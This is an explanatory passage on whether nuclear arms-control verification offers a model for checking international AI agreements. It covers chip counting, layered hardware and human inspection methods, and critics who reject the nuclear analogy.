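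Nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA at first inspected only research reactors, then all declared plants, and began searching seriously for secret ones only after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that governments can easily strengthen later. Baker also recommends developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. By Baker's rough calculations, AI inspections would then cost less than nuclear ones or, at worst, less than ten times as much.

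This record gives weaker support for counting past production. Sensors detected nuclear tests as they happened, and inspectors counted missiles at known bases. None of these agreements required a complete account of the plutonium and HEU that the superpowers had made. Inspectors have attempted something like that only in much smaller programmes. It took years in South Africa, and they never completed it in North Korea. The absence of known failures also doesn't rule out undiscovered violations.

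Good verification has not always been enough to sustain a treaty. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, points out that several nuclear arms control agreements have collapsed. During its invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons and one of Baker's main examples.

By 2025, Baker and colleagues were relying less on any single method and proposed six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect violators could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress, while the non-hardware layers could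 offer some assurance with little preparation.

Imperfect detection methods can work well in combination. If three methods each had an independent 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, at least one would succeed 87.5 percent of the time. But whistleblower programmes and interviews are not fully independent, because they depend on many of the same people. A government that gave the work only to loyal staff would weaken both. And a device attached to a known chip cannot detect one that someone hid years earlier, so a search for old chips would depend mostly on records, intelligence and people.

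### Critics of the comparison

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) rejects the nuclear model for AI altogether, for three reasons: AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, it has no input as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium, and its strategic value rises gradually. It recommends standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications instead of an "IAEA for AI".

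AI chips have many uses, which is a good argument against a simple cap on them. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers of leading models used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to ordinary commercial work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. But governments can count chips without capping them. Baker and colleagues propose applying rules only to projects that use thousands of chips for months.

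The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, similarly argues that it is a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap, because the real contest is over industrial inputs. If so, chips are among the most important of those inputs, and rivals have good reason to want reliable figures for each other's stocks.

On the second point, AI Frontiers cites the smuggling of NVIDIA chips into China and expects Chinese companies to eventually catch up with the few leading chipmakers. Smuggling shows that it is hard to keep chips from a determined buyer, but that is a different task from counting them, and smuggling makes an accurate count more useful. The spread of chipmaking is a more serious problem, because each new fab outside the agreement would add chips that inspectors could not trace. AI Frontiers also points out that better algorithms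 can make up for a shortage of chips. Inspectors have no good answer to this, because better algorithms steadily lower the number of hidden chips they would need to detect.

In an ordinary competition, small counting errors are less dangerous for AI chips than for fissile material, because the value of AI grows gradually with the number of chips. A country's first few bombs can change its position in the world, but a country that hid 1 percent of the world's chips would still be far behind the leading developers. If a treaty had stopped all the other developers, however, the same chips could put that country in the lead.

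An article on the national security website War on the Rocks calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Arms control offers ways to think about what inspectors need to see, which secrets they might learn, and how much uncertainty governments can accept. But verification can't create a shared interest in restraint between rival governments.
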